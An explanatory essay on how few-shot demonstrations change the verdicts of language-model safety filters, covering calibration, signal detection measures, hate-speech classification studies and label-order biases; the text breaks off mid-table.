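# When in-context examples make language models worse at safety judgments

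## How a prompted language model decides that a text is unsafe

Social networks and AI companies screen text for threats, hate, sexual material and instructions for doing harm. Large language models, programs that have learned from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, now do much of this screening. A developer can turn such a model into a safety filter without further training by writing a prompt that sets out the rules and asks whether a given text breaks them. The prompt may also include a few sample texts with the right answers, called demonstrations or in-context examples. Developers add them hoping to show the model how to tell safe text from unsafe text, but sometimes the model makes more mistakes with the examples than without them.

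### The parts of a moderation prompt

Here is a small prompt for catching violent threats. It has no demonstrations, which makes it zero-shot.

```
Policy: A text is unsafe if it threatens, encourages or
helps with violence against people. Otherwise it is safe.
Answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe".
```

Text: If he parks there again I'll slash more than his tyres.
Label:
```

The four-shot version asks the same question after four demonstrations.

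```
Policy: A text is unsafe if it threatens, encourages or
helps with violence against people. Otherwise it is safe.
Answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe".

Text: The film ends with a gunfight on a bridge.
Label: safe

Text: Someone should burn that family's house down tonight.
Label: unsafe

Text: How do I kill a process that has frozen?
Label: safe

Text: Tell me where she works and I'll make her sorry.
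Label: unsafe

Text: If he parks there again I'll slash more than his tyres.
Label:
```

The first lines are the instruction, or policy. "Safe" and "unsafe" are the label words, and the verbalizer maps each class to its word; a developer could also have chosen "no" and "yes". The remark about parking is the text to be judged. Everything else in the prompt is context. A few-shot prompt has a handful of demonstrations, and a k-shot prompt has exactly k. The demonstrations leave the model's weights unchanged and affect the answer only by preceding the question in the prompt.

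Prompts used in practice are longer but have the same structure. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes few-shot prompts with two to four examples for each category of harm, including safe examples that look harmful, like the frozen process above. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, which is about 3,000 words long. Meta's policy, by their count, is about 26,000. In a separate set-up, they gave models ten past decisions for every label plus ten safe posts.

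### From probabilities to a verdict

When the model reaches the last "Label:", it assigns a probability to every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. Say it gives 0.54 to "unsafe" and 0.36 to "safe", and scatters the remaining 0.10 over other continuations. The filter ignores that remainder and rescales the two label words so that they add up to 1. With x for the text to be judged and C for the context:

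P(unsafe) = P("unsafe" | x, C) / ( P("unsafe" | x, C) + P("safe" | x, C) )

The share here is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.60. The filter picks the label word with the largest share, so with two labels it flags any text whose unsafe label has a share above 0.5. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule, written in terms of the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

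Changing the context C can change the unsafe probability of a fixed text, even when the change ought to be irrelevant. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) gave the same inputs to seven models that read both images and text, using 15 wordings of the same task. The unsafe probability of a given input varied with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 on average, enough to move many inputs across the 0.5 line without any demonstrations in the prompt. Liu and colleagues asked a safety model to judge a chatbot's reply, but replaced the reply with a single blank space. The average probability of "safe" was still 62% when the user's message was harmless and 29% when it was harmful.

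P(unsafe) is a poor measure of both how bad a text is and how likely the verdict is to be right. *BingoGuard* (2025) reports that, among texts that are actually unsafe, the probability of the word "unsafe" is only weakly related to severity. Weng and colleagues found that, with a typical prompt, a model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark.

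Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that take a policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies, and then give a conclusion. The label probability becomes P(y | x, C, r), where y is a label word and r is the model's reasoning. Demonstrations can then affect the label indirectly, by influencing r, and directly, because they are still in the prompt when the model picks the label.

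In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared reading the label probabilities straight after the prompt with reading them after the model had finished reasoning. For one harmless text, the probability of the "unsafe" label rose from 9% before reasoning to 99% after it. Reasoning generally improved accuracy at the usual 0.5 cut-off. But it also pushed scores, including wrong ones, close to 0 or 1, so the filter caught fewer unsafe texts when the researchers raised the cut-off until it flagged no more than 1% of safe texts. Under that limit, one of their fine-tuned models caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

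Outsiders cannot always see these probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared 13 moderation models on the same texts. For one of them, a reasoning model behind an OpenAI interface, Hu could record only the verdict and the model's stated confidence.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that a filter reads 100 texts, of which 20 are unsafe.

| | Filter answers "unsafe" | Filter answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
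| 20 unsafe texts | 16 | 4 |
| 80 safe texts | 8 | 72 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags, 16 of 20, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags, 8 of 80, or 0.10. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high recall cannot make up for low precision. F1 with "safe" as the class of interest is 0.92, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.83. A filter that labeled every text safe would have 80% accuracy on these texts but a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

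Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful text is. Annotators judged 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts in Majumdar and colleagues' collection to be unsafe. A safety model called Shieldstral caught 96% of those, but its precision was 0.07 because it flagged about a third of all posts. On a second set of posts, most of them harmful, its precision was 0.85.

A single score also doesn't show which mistake a model tends to make. Hu tested two small open models on benchmarks with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Demonstrations that push a model towards answering "safe" could therefore help Llama-3.1-8B but make OLMo-2-7B miss even more harmful texts.

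### Threshold shift and loss of discrimination

Such pushes are easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(unsafe) divided by P(safe). Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and anything above zero gives the verdict "unsafe". The parking remark has a P(unsafe) of 0.60, or log-odds of 0.41. If the four demonstrations subtract 1, the log-odds drop to −0.59, a probability of 0.36, and the verdict flips to "safe".

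Whether this is a serious loss depends on how the demonstrations affect the scores of other texts. The table gives P(unsafe), with log-odds in brackets, for the parking remark and two other texts. In the third column, the demonstrations lower the log-odds of every text by 1. In the last column, they lower the log-odds of the two threats by 1 but raise the log-odds of a harmless scene from a crime novel by 0.3.

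| Text | No demonstrations | Same push on all | Uneven push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat (unsafe) | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.77 (1.20) | 0.77 (1.20) |
| Parking remark (unsafe) | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.36 (−0.59) | 0.36 (−0.59) |
| Crime-novel scene (safe) | 0.45 (−0.20) | 0.23 (−1.20) | 0.52 (0.10) |

When every text gets the same push, their order doesn't change. The filter is less likely to answer "unsafe", but moving the cut-off from 0 to −1 restores every original verdict. This kind of change is called a threshold shift. The uneven push moves the novel above the parking remark, so no cut-off can flag the remark and pass the novel. The filter has lost discrimination, the ability to rank harmful texts above harmless ones.

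The two faults need different corrections. Bias calibration, which measures a prompt's bias towards one label and rescales the probabilities to remove it, can correct a uniform shift but not a scrambled order. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, corrects neither fault. It divides all log-odds by one positive constant, so a text above zero stays above zero and, as both Liu and colleagues and Hu point out, no verdict changes.

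Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives each quantity its own measure. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, write them as

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ ( z(H) + z(FA) )

where H is the hit rate (recall), FA is the false positive rate, and z converts a rate into its position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, a higher c more reluctance to flag. The filter in the confusion matrix has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Suppose that a new prompt makes it catch 11 of the 20 unsafe texts and wrongly flag 2 of the 80 safe ones. Then d′ is 2.09, practically the same, while c has jumped to 0.92. Accuracy has gone up from 88% to 89% and macro-F1 has gone down from 0.83 to 0.80. The headline scores disagree about whether the new prompt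 is better, and neither of them reveals that only the threshold has moved. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that rates damage to buildings, warns of the reverse case: where a benchmark has many positive cases, readiness to flag can raise recall, accuracy and macro-F1 together while discrimination stands still or gets worse.

Both formulas assume that scores for safe and unsafe texts form bell curves of equal width. When the probabilities are available, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids that assumption, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so shifting every score by the same amount does not change it.

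There is some evidence that a change of context usually shifts a model's threshold more than its discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the difference had the same sign in every model. Making the instructions more explicit also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested three models that checked worked solutions for errors. Including an earlier episode of auditing and repair in the prompt cut false alarms by 2.8 to 6.5 percentage points and detection by 0.3 to 1.6, with no detectable gain in discrimination. Neither study used labelled demonstrations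 of harm, so I would treat a threshold shift only as the first thing to suspect when examples change a filter's verdicts.

### Filters, guard models and refusals

A developer can build a safety filter from a general model or a guard model. A general model that gets its rules from the prompt, with or without demonstrations, is called a prompt-based guardrail. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label texts as safe or unsafe. Inan and colleagues made Llama Guard by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on part of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. The two kinds overlap, since Llama Guard also accepts new policies and demonstrations in its prompt, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy a developer supplies.

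Fine-tuning teaches a model a particular idea of harm, and a prompt may not override it. On random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.14 for Llama Guard 4 under its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general model that Meta built it from reached 0.44 with the same policy. Guard models did better in Hu's tests, where all four raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average, although Llama-3.1-8B raised so many that it inflated that average. One of the four guard models missed 34.5% of the harmful texts, and another missed 50.2%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still beat its policy-reading models.

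Judging a text also differs from refusing a request. A chatbot may decline a question that it would label safe, or answer one that it would label unsafe. The output format of *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) has separate entries for whether the user's message is safe, whether the reply is safe, and whether the reply is a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted refusals, and they caution that their d′ does not directly measure whether a model can recognise a harmful request. About a third of the responses in their experiment were requests for clarification, which they counted as non-refusals whether or not the model had recognised the danger. A moderation prompt that ends in "Label:" does not allow for such requests, because the model has to answer with one of the label words.

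## Measured gains and losses from adding examples to harm classification

The simplest way to test whether labelled examples help a model classify harm is to give it the same texts twice, once with only the instruction and once with examples added, and compare the scores. Researchers have done this with tweets, forum posts and chatbot replies since at least 2021. Examples have raised scores about as often as they have lowered them, and a single study can contain large changes in both directions.

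### Hate-speech detection from 2021 to 2026

Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, presented XGLM, a Meta model trained on text in 30 languages. They tested how well XGLM, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI and their own English-only model, each with about 7 billion parameters, could recognise hateful tweets. For each of five languages they used 500 hateful tweets and 500 others, so chance accuracy was 50%. They put the words "The sentence is" before each tweet and completed them in ten ways, five harmless ("normal", "ok") and five not ("racist", "hateful"). They took the most probable completion as the model's classification. In the four-shot version, they put four labelled tweets first and averaged the results over five random draws of these examples.

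The table gives percentages without and with the four examples, for prompts whose fixed wording was in English.

| | English | Italian | Portuguese | Polish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, accuracy | 59.2 → 53.6 | 61.8 → 54.8 | 55.8 → 53.2 | 58.7 → 54.5 | 55.6 → 53.7 |
| XGLM, accuracy | 56.0 → 50.4 | 60.4 → 50.7 | 50.8 → 56.8 | 47.0 → 51.0 | 53.1 → 50.7 |
| XGLM, recall | 77.2 → 14.9 | 95.4 → 18.8 | 80.4 → 18.8 | 53.8 → 15.8 | 95.8 → 19.5 |

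GPT-3 lost accuracy in every language. Accuracy was lower with four examples in 19 of 27 comparisons, which covered all three models and every pairing of prompt language with tweet language.

XGLM's recall fell far more than its accuracy. On English tweets, the share of hateful tweets it caught fell from 77% to 15%. The false positive rate, which follows from accuracy and recall because the two classes were equally large, fell from 65% to 14%. In signal detection terms, c (the threshold for flagging a tweet) rose from −0.57 to 1.06, while d′ (the ability to separate the two classes) fell from 0.35 to 0.04. Averaging over draws with different thresholds makes d′ look somewhat lower than it is, but the model still flagged hateful tweets at nearly the same rate as the rest, so it had practically stopped telling them apart.

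Examples could also make a model flag more tweets. When the prompt and the tweets were both in Polish, the English-only model flagged almost no tweets without examples (0.2% recall) and most of them with four examples (77.8% recall). Its accuracy barely changed, from 50.1% to 50.9%.

With only one example in the prompt, the models tended to repeat its label instead of judging the tweet. Label copying would explain why a few examples could change the classifications so much without improving them. Four examples raised XGLM's accuracy by about one percentage point in tests of story endings and of logical inference, but examples did not improve its harm classification.

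Later studies of hate speech had similar problems. Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models for Real-World Hate Speech Detection*, got worse results from few-shot prompts than from zero-shot ones. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection Across Languages?*, found benefits that varied by language. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, cite both papers to support what they found with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Without examples, the model averaged 50.4 points out of 100, mostly in macro-F1, on 17 tasks from nine collections of hateful, offensive or toxic text. They could not write a few-shot prompt that matched this score.

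This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Edman and colleagues left the few-shot scores out of their paper, so readers can't tell how much the examples lowered performance, how many prompts they tried, or whether the examples helped on some of the 17 tasks. Two of the three authors had also worked on the 2025 study. On the other hand, the prompt they failed to beat was not strong. It contained no definitions or annotation guidelines, and they describe it as unoptimised.

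### Two-way verdicts

The most careful selection of examples has done little to improve the classification of plain toxicity. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) had students label about 11,500 texts, some from social media and some written by GPT-3, as toxic or not. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 982 of these texts. Without examples, the models reached accuracies between 0.73 and 0.77. The few-shot prompts included up to six texts from the training data, chosen as the most similar to the text being judged. Only GPT-4o improved on its zero-shot score, and it needed at least three examples to do so.

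Accuracy may have had little room to improve, since RoBERTa, an older and far smaller language model, reached only 0.79 after fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the labelled texts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, chose a task on which models' judgments are likely to differ from the labels. They asked 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 to flag remarks that they found toxic but adults had judged harmless. "You're playing really variously!" can be a joke from a friend and an insult from a stranger, so the prompt included who had made the remark, along with the young person's age and gender. The models had to decide whether a remark was toxic, which of seven types of toxicity it showed, and whether the risk was low, medium or high. The table shows accuracy without and with examples in an otherwise identical prompt.

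| Model | Toxic or not | Type (7 classes) | Risk (3 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.677 → 0.700 | 0.344 → 0.341 | 0.570 → 0.566 |
| GLM-4, 9B | 0.644 → 0.651 | 0.471 → 0.440 | 0.302 → 0.364 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.658 → 0.622 | 0.531 → 0.481 | 0.135 → 0.284 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.572 → 0.482 | 0.504 → 0.476 | 0.192 → 0.124 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 7B | 0.599 → 0.614 | 0.323 → 0.220 | 0.481 → 0.411 |

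On the toxic-or-not question, adding examples improved three models and made two worse. The gains were small, and GLM-4's 0.7 points may be noise. Llama 3.1 lost nine points of accuracy and almost twenty points of F1, from 0.573 to 0.375. When F1 falls that much more than accuracy, the model has probably started giving one answer most of the time. Li and colleagues do not say how many examples they used or how they chose them, so their results can't be linked to a particular number of examples.

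Examples did much better in a test of chatbot replies. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, collected 1,442 malicious requests and paired each with one harmful answer and one refusal. Thirteen models judged the answers one at a time as "safe" or "unsafe", with and without three handwritten examples in the prompt. Ten of the thirteen made fewer errors with the examples. These are some of the error rates, in percent:

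| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 50.1 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 15.1 | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 26.7 | 34.7 |

ChatGLM3 did no better than chance without examples, and adding three removed more than two thirds of its errors. No other study discussed here reports a gain that large on a harm task.

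It is less clear that the models got better at recognising harm. Mou and colleagues searched each reply for the expected keyword and compared it with the correct label, so a model could also fail by answering in the wrong form. In a related test, where the models had to choose the better of two answers, Llama 2 13B failed on 31.6% of the questions, refusing to do the task on 13.9% and picking the wrong answer on 17.8%. An example showing the required form could prevent refusals and wrongly formatted replies without teaching the model anything about harm.

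The test material also offered a shortcut. The researchers wrote the opening sentence of each harmful answer, such as "Sure, here is the most effective way", and the harmless answers were refusals. A model could learn from three examples that refusals are safe and eager answers are unsafe, but that rule would not help it judge tweets.

Results were worse on the multiple-choice test, which used the same requests and answers. With three examples, eight models improved and five got worse, including the two that had made the fewest mistakes without examples. GPT-4-turbo's wrong choices rose from 93 to 356 out of 1,442, and Claude 3 Haiku's rose from 62 to 180. Examples helped in 18 of 26 comparisons and caused severe losses for two of the three proprietary models, although Mou and colleagues conclude that examples help almost all models identify harmful content.

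### Sorting harm into kinds

Many moderation systems need to know more than whether a text is harmful. They may have to send threats to one team and sexual content to another, or work out which group a post attacks. Atil and colleagues also asked their four models to identify the target from 24 possible answers, including "no target". All four improved with examples. Adding one similar text as an example raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.48 to 0.64.

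The likely reason is that the labelling scheme has conventions that are hard to guess. It counts Mexicans separately from Latinos, puts immigrants under refugees, and labels attacks on private individuals "no target". The prompt mentioned these rules, but an example shows how to apply them. Examples also helped models mark the toxic words in a text, another task with a strict format. Both Llama models improved with one example, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed two.

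Telling GPT-4o which group a text was about mainly made it flag fewer texts as toxic. Its recall fell from 0.85 to 0.68, its precision rose from 0.70 to 0.74, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73.

In the study of young people's judgements, all five models became less accurate at sorting remarks by type when given examples. Some of the accuracy they lost had come from overusing one label. About half of the remarks in the collection counted as "offensive language", and Llama 3.1 had given that label to nearly everything. It recognised 95% of the offensive remarks but only 1% of the discriminatory ones, and still had an accuracy of 0.504. On such data, a model that spreads its answers over more types can lose accuracy while becoming more useful. But F1 also fell in all five models, so a better spread of answers does not account for the losses.

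In the risk ratings, by contrast, one of the gains only reversed an earlier loss. Examples raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 0.135 to 0.284, but it had already scored 0.284 with a shorter prompt that had no examples and no details about the young person. Adding the details had led it to overestimate the risk, and it recognised 89% of the high-risk remarks but only 19% of the low-risk ones. Around 60% of the remarks in the collection were low-risk, so a program that always answered "low" would probably have beaten every model in the table.

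*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) tested larger models with many more examples. HateXplain divides posts into hateful, offensive and normal. Latent Hate divides tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate. Implicit Hate sorts the implicitly hateful tweets into six kinds, such as irony, incitement to violence and white grievance. The prompts that the paper calls "16-shot" had 16 examples for each class, or 48 in total for each of the first two tasks and 96 for the third. The table gives macro-F1 without examples and the average over three draws of examples.

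| Model | HateXplain | Latent Hate | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.25 | 0.42 → 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.57 → 0.38 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.49 → 0.48 |

Adding examples raised scores in five cases and lowered them in seven. All four models did worse on the six-way task, although Qwen2.5's score barely fell. GPT-5-chat gained six and nine points on the three-way tasks but lost eighteen on the six-way one.

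GPT-4o-mini's results need a different explanation. The classes in the test sets were equally large, so random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.33 with three classes and 0.17 with six. With examples, GPT-4o-mini scored below chance on all three tasks. Examples that merely confused the model should not have that effect. Perhaps it began giving only one or two labels, or answering in a form that the researchers' program could not read. Edman and colleagues saw the second problem in a very small fine-tuned model, which scored below chance on several tasks because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no" when required.

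### The luck of the draw

Average scores don't show how much results depend on which examples are in the prompt. On Implicit Hate, GPT-5-chat scored 0.29 with one draw of 96 examples and 0.51 with another that had the same number of examples for each class. GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.30 to 0.51 on the same task. On HateXplain, GPT-5-chat stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, so the spread depends on the task as well as the model.

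Nghiem and colleagues report the lowest and highest score across draws of examples for each model and task, so the zero-shot score can be compared with the full range. In three of the twelve comparisons, even the worst draw beat the zero-shot prompt (GPT-5-chat on HateXplain, and GPT-5-chat and Qwen2.5 on Latent Hate). In five, even the best draw scored below it (GPT-4o-mini on all three tasks, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat on Implicit Hate). In the other four, whether examples helped depended on the draw. For GPT-4.1 on HateXplain, a test with a single set of examples could have shown a loss of eight points or a gain of five.

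Three draws are too few to establish the full range, which may well be wider. Most of the other studies provide even less information about the range. Lin and colleagues averaged over five draws, but Mou and colleagues used one handwritten set of three examples for each kind of test. With three different examples, GPT-4-turbo's increase from 93 errors to 356 might have been smaller or might not have happened. Zero-shot scores also depend partly on luck, because each comes from one wording of the instruction, and Weng and colleagues found that rewording alone can change a model's scores considerably.

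### What separates the gains from the losses

The table lists the comparisons for which the studies report an outcome, grouped by number of classes. The last column counts how often a model scored higher with examples than without.

| Task | Classes | Examples in the prompt | Higher with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets in five languages | 2 | 4, random | 8 of 27 |
| Toxic texts | 2 | up to 6, similar | 1 of 4 |
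| Remarks toxic to young people | 2 | number not given | 3 of 5 |
| Chatbot replies, one at a time | 2 | 3, handwritten | 10 of 13 |
| Chatbot replies, better of two | 2 | 3, handwritten | 8 of 13 |
| Risk to young people | 3 | number not given | 2 of 5 |
| HateXplain | 3 | 48, random | 2 of 4 |
| Latent Hate | 3 | 48, random | 3 of 4 |
| Implicit Hate | 6 | 96, random | 0 of 4 |
| Type of toxicity to young people | 7 | number not given | 0 of 5 |
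| Targeted group | 24 | up to 6, similar | 4 of 4 |

The number of classes does not explain the pattern. No model gained on the tasks with six or seven classes, but the 24-way task is the only one on which every model improved. Nghiem and colleagues also doubled the number of examples when they went from three classes to six, so the losses on Implicit Hate could come from the finer distinctions, the longer prompt, or both.

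Using similar examples does not guarantee better results either. Atil and colleagues used the same search method for every task, and the examples it found helped all their models identify the target but helped only one recognise toxicity. They mention early experiments in which similar examples worked well, but their published comparison does not include random examples. It is therefore still unclear from this evidence whether similarity helps with harm classification in particular.

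A model's zero-shot score is a better guide to whether examples will help. In the multiple-choice test of chatbot replies, all four models with a zero-shot error rate below 10% got worse with examples, and eight of the other nine improved. When the models judged the replies one at a time, all seven with a zero-shot error rate above 30% improved, by 8 to 35 percentage points, while the remaining six split evenly. The results on the 2021 tweets fit this pattern too. Accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons where it had been 54% or more without examples, and rose in 7 of the 11 where it had been lower.

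Some of this is bound to happen by chance, because scores that are unusually low or high by accident tend to move back toward the average when anything about the prompt changes. With four examples, the accuracies on the 2021 tweets all ended up between 47% and 57%, wherever they had started. Choosing cut-offs after seeing the results also makes a pattern look cleaner than it is. A proper test would require improving the instruction first, then adding the same examples to both the old and the new version. Qwen2.5's risk ratings come closest to such a test, and there the examples only made up for a bad prompt.

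A weak baseline doesn't guarantee that adding examples will help. Qwen3-4B started from an average of 50.4 points, and Edman and colleagues still found no examples that improved it. GPT-4o-mini had its lowest zero-shot score, 0.42, on Implicit Hate, and that score fell by 27 points when examples were added.

Disagreement over the labels could also matter, because two or three examples give a model little information about a boundary that people draw differently. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the texts of Atil and colleagues, it was 0.56 for toxicity, where examples rarely helped, and 0.66 for the targeted group, where they always helped. But it was only 0.55 for marking the toxic words, and examples helped there too. Examples had their best record on binary classification with the chatbot replies, whose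 labels followed from how the researchers had produced them, but those replies were also unusually easy to classify.

The disputed labels evidently contained a pattern that a model could learn, not just noise. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4 on part of their collection, its accuracy on the remarks that young people found toxic rose from 0.644 to 0.732. With examples in the prompt, it rose to 0.651. On risk, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.302 to 0.591, and examples raised it to 0.364. But fine-tuning used thousands of labelled remarks, so the gap does not prove that models learn poorly from examples in a prompt.

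Language explains little of what the studies found. In 2021, two of the three models lost accuracy on English tweets when given examples. Lin and colleagues' English-only model also lost accuracy with examples on all four sets of tweets they translated into English, from Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Spanish. Its best zero-shot score was 62.8%, on the translated Polish tweets, and four examples lowered that to 53.9%. Li and colleagues worked only with Chinese, and their labels, texts and prompts all differ from those of the English studies, so comparing the results would not isolate the effect of language.

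The age of the models limits these findings. The 2021 models predate today's chat models, which may not share their tendency to copy a single label. Most of the big gains on chatbot replies come from small open models of 2023 and 2024, which often had trouble answering in the required format. Newer models may not have this problem. GPT-5-chat, which Nghiem and colleagues used in September 2025, is the most recent large model with scores both with and without examples. The studies include almost no reasoning models. Atil and colleagues tried examples only on models without built-in reasoning, and the "DeepSeek-R1" in the youth study is a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the original. With examples, it gained 1.5 points on toxicity but lost 7 on risk and more than 10 on type.

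## How the proportion and order of example labels shift the verdict

Each random draw of examples determines which texts the model sees, how many of them carry each label, and which label comes last. The proportion and order of the labels alone can change the model's verdicts substantially. Models tend to give the label that is most common among the examples (majority-label bias) and labels that appear near the end of the prompt (recency bias). Either bias can push a filter towards "safe" or "unsafe" regardless of the text it is judging.

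### Sentiment experiments with GPT-3

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured both biases in GPT-3, mostly in a version with 2.7 billion parameters. Its main test was SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled Positive or Negative. The two classes were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) tested ten sets of four labelled film reviews, trying each set in every possible order. Reordering alone could move the model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With only two examples, a complaint about a Disney sequel and praise for a quiet independent film, accuracy was 88.5% when the praise came last and 51.3% when the complaint did.

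To find out why, Zhao and colleagues varied the mix and order of the labels and counted how often the model answered Positive. When one class had more examples, the model chose that class far too often. Even with equal numbers, order skewed the answers, and two Positives followed by two Negatives made the model answer Negative most of the time. The final label could also outweigh the majority. After three Positives and one Negative, nearly 90% of the answers were Negative. Since half of the reviews were positive, a model that answers this way cannot get much more than 60% right.

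Recency also affected a task without fixed labels, in which GPT-3 had to complete statements of fact such as "Obama was born in". After four worked examples, it repeated the answers from the first two about 8 percentage points more often than was correct, the answer from the third 14 points more often, and the answer from the fourth 16 points more often.

A prompt with a single example has the most lopsided label mix possible. Zhao and colleagues found that the model often repeated that example's label, as Lin and colleagues' models did with hateful tweets. The table gives percent accuracy with no examples and with one, averaged over five draws.

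| Task | Classes | GPT-3, 2.7B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 57.2 → 67.3 | 71.6 → 93.3 |
| Logical inference (RTE) | 2 | 44.8 → 49.6 | 57.8 → 62.9 |
| Logical inference (CB) | 3 | 44.6 → 33.8 | 30.4 → 50.9 |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 44.7 → 33.0 | 43.9 → 62.1 |
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 31.0 → 24.3 | 47.4 → 57.7 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 36.0 → 25.9 | 22.0 → 79.3 |

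The small model lost accuracy on four of the six tasks, while the large one gained on all six. Even the small model did not always copy the one label. If it had, it would have scored about 7% on DBPedia.

### A cut-off in the wrong place

The examples hurt sentiment classification mostly by shifting the threshold that best separated positive from negative reviews, while leaving the model's ability to rank them largely intact. For one prompt, Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of "Positive" for 25 reviews. Many negative reviews scored above 0.5, so the model called them positive, but most of the positive reviews scored higher. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94% with the same model and prompt.

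Finding the value 0.68 required labelled reviews, which developers who rely on a handful of examples may not have. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed contextual calibration, a form of bias calibration that needs no labelled data beyond the examples. It estimates how much the prompt biases the model toward one label by testing the model on a content-free input, which should give it no reason to prefer either label.

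Take a prompt with two examples, "Subpar acting" (Negative) and "Beautiful film" (Positive), followed by "N/A" as the review to be judged. An unbiased model would give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8% and Negative 38.2%. The correction divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A":

q(y) = P(y | x, C) / P(y | "N/A", C)

Here x is the review, C is the rest of the prompt, and y is a label. The filter then picks the label with the larger q. Suppose that a review scores 58% Positive, which would normally make the verdict Positive. The corrected scores are

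Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

and the verdict flips to Negative. The model did favour Positive for this review, but less than it did for no review at all.

In log-odds, the division becomes a subtraction. If L(x) is the log-odds of Positive for review x, the corrected value is L(x) − L("N/A"). For this review, that is 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16, or a probability of 0.46. The correction subtracts the same 0.48 from every review's log-odds, so the order of the scores stays the same. With two labels, contextual calibration moves the cut-off from 0.5 to the probability of Positive that the model gives "N/A", here 0.618.

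Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a mask token. With one example, GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 66.5% to 79.0% with this average, 74.2% with "N/A" alone, and 69.1% with the word "the". Random strings of letters worked about as well as the average.

The table shows what the correction did for the 2.7-billion-parameter model on SST-2, again in percent.

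| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
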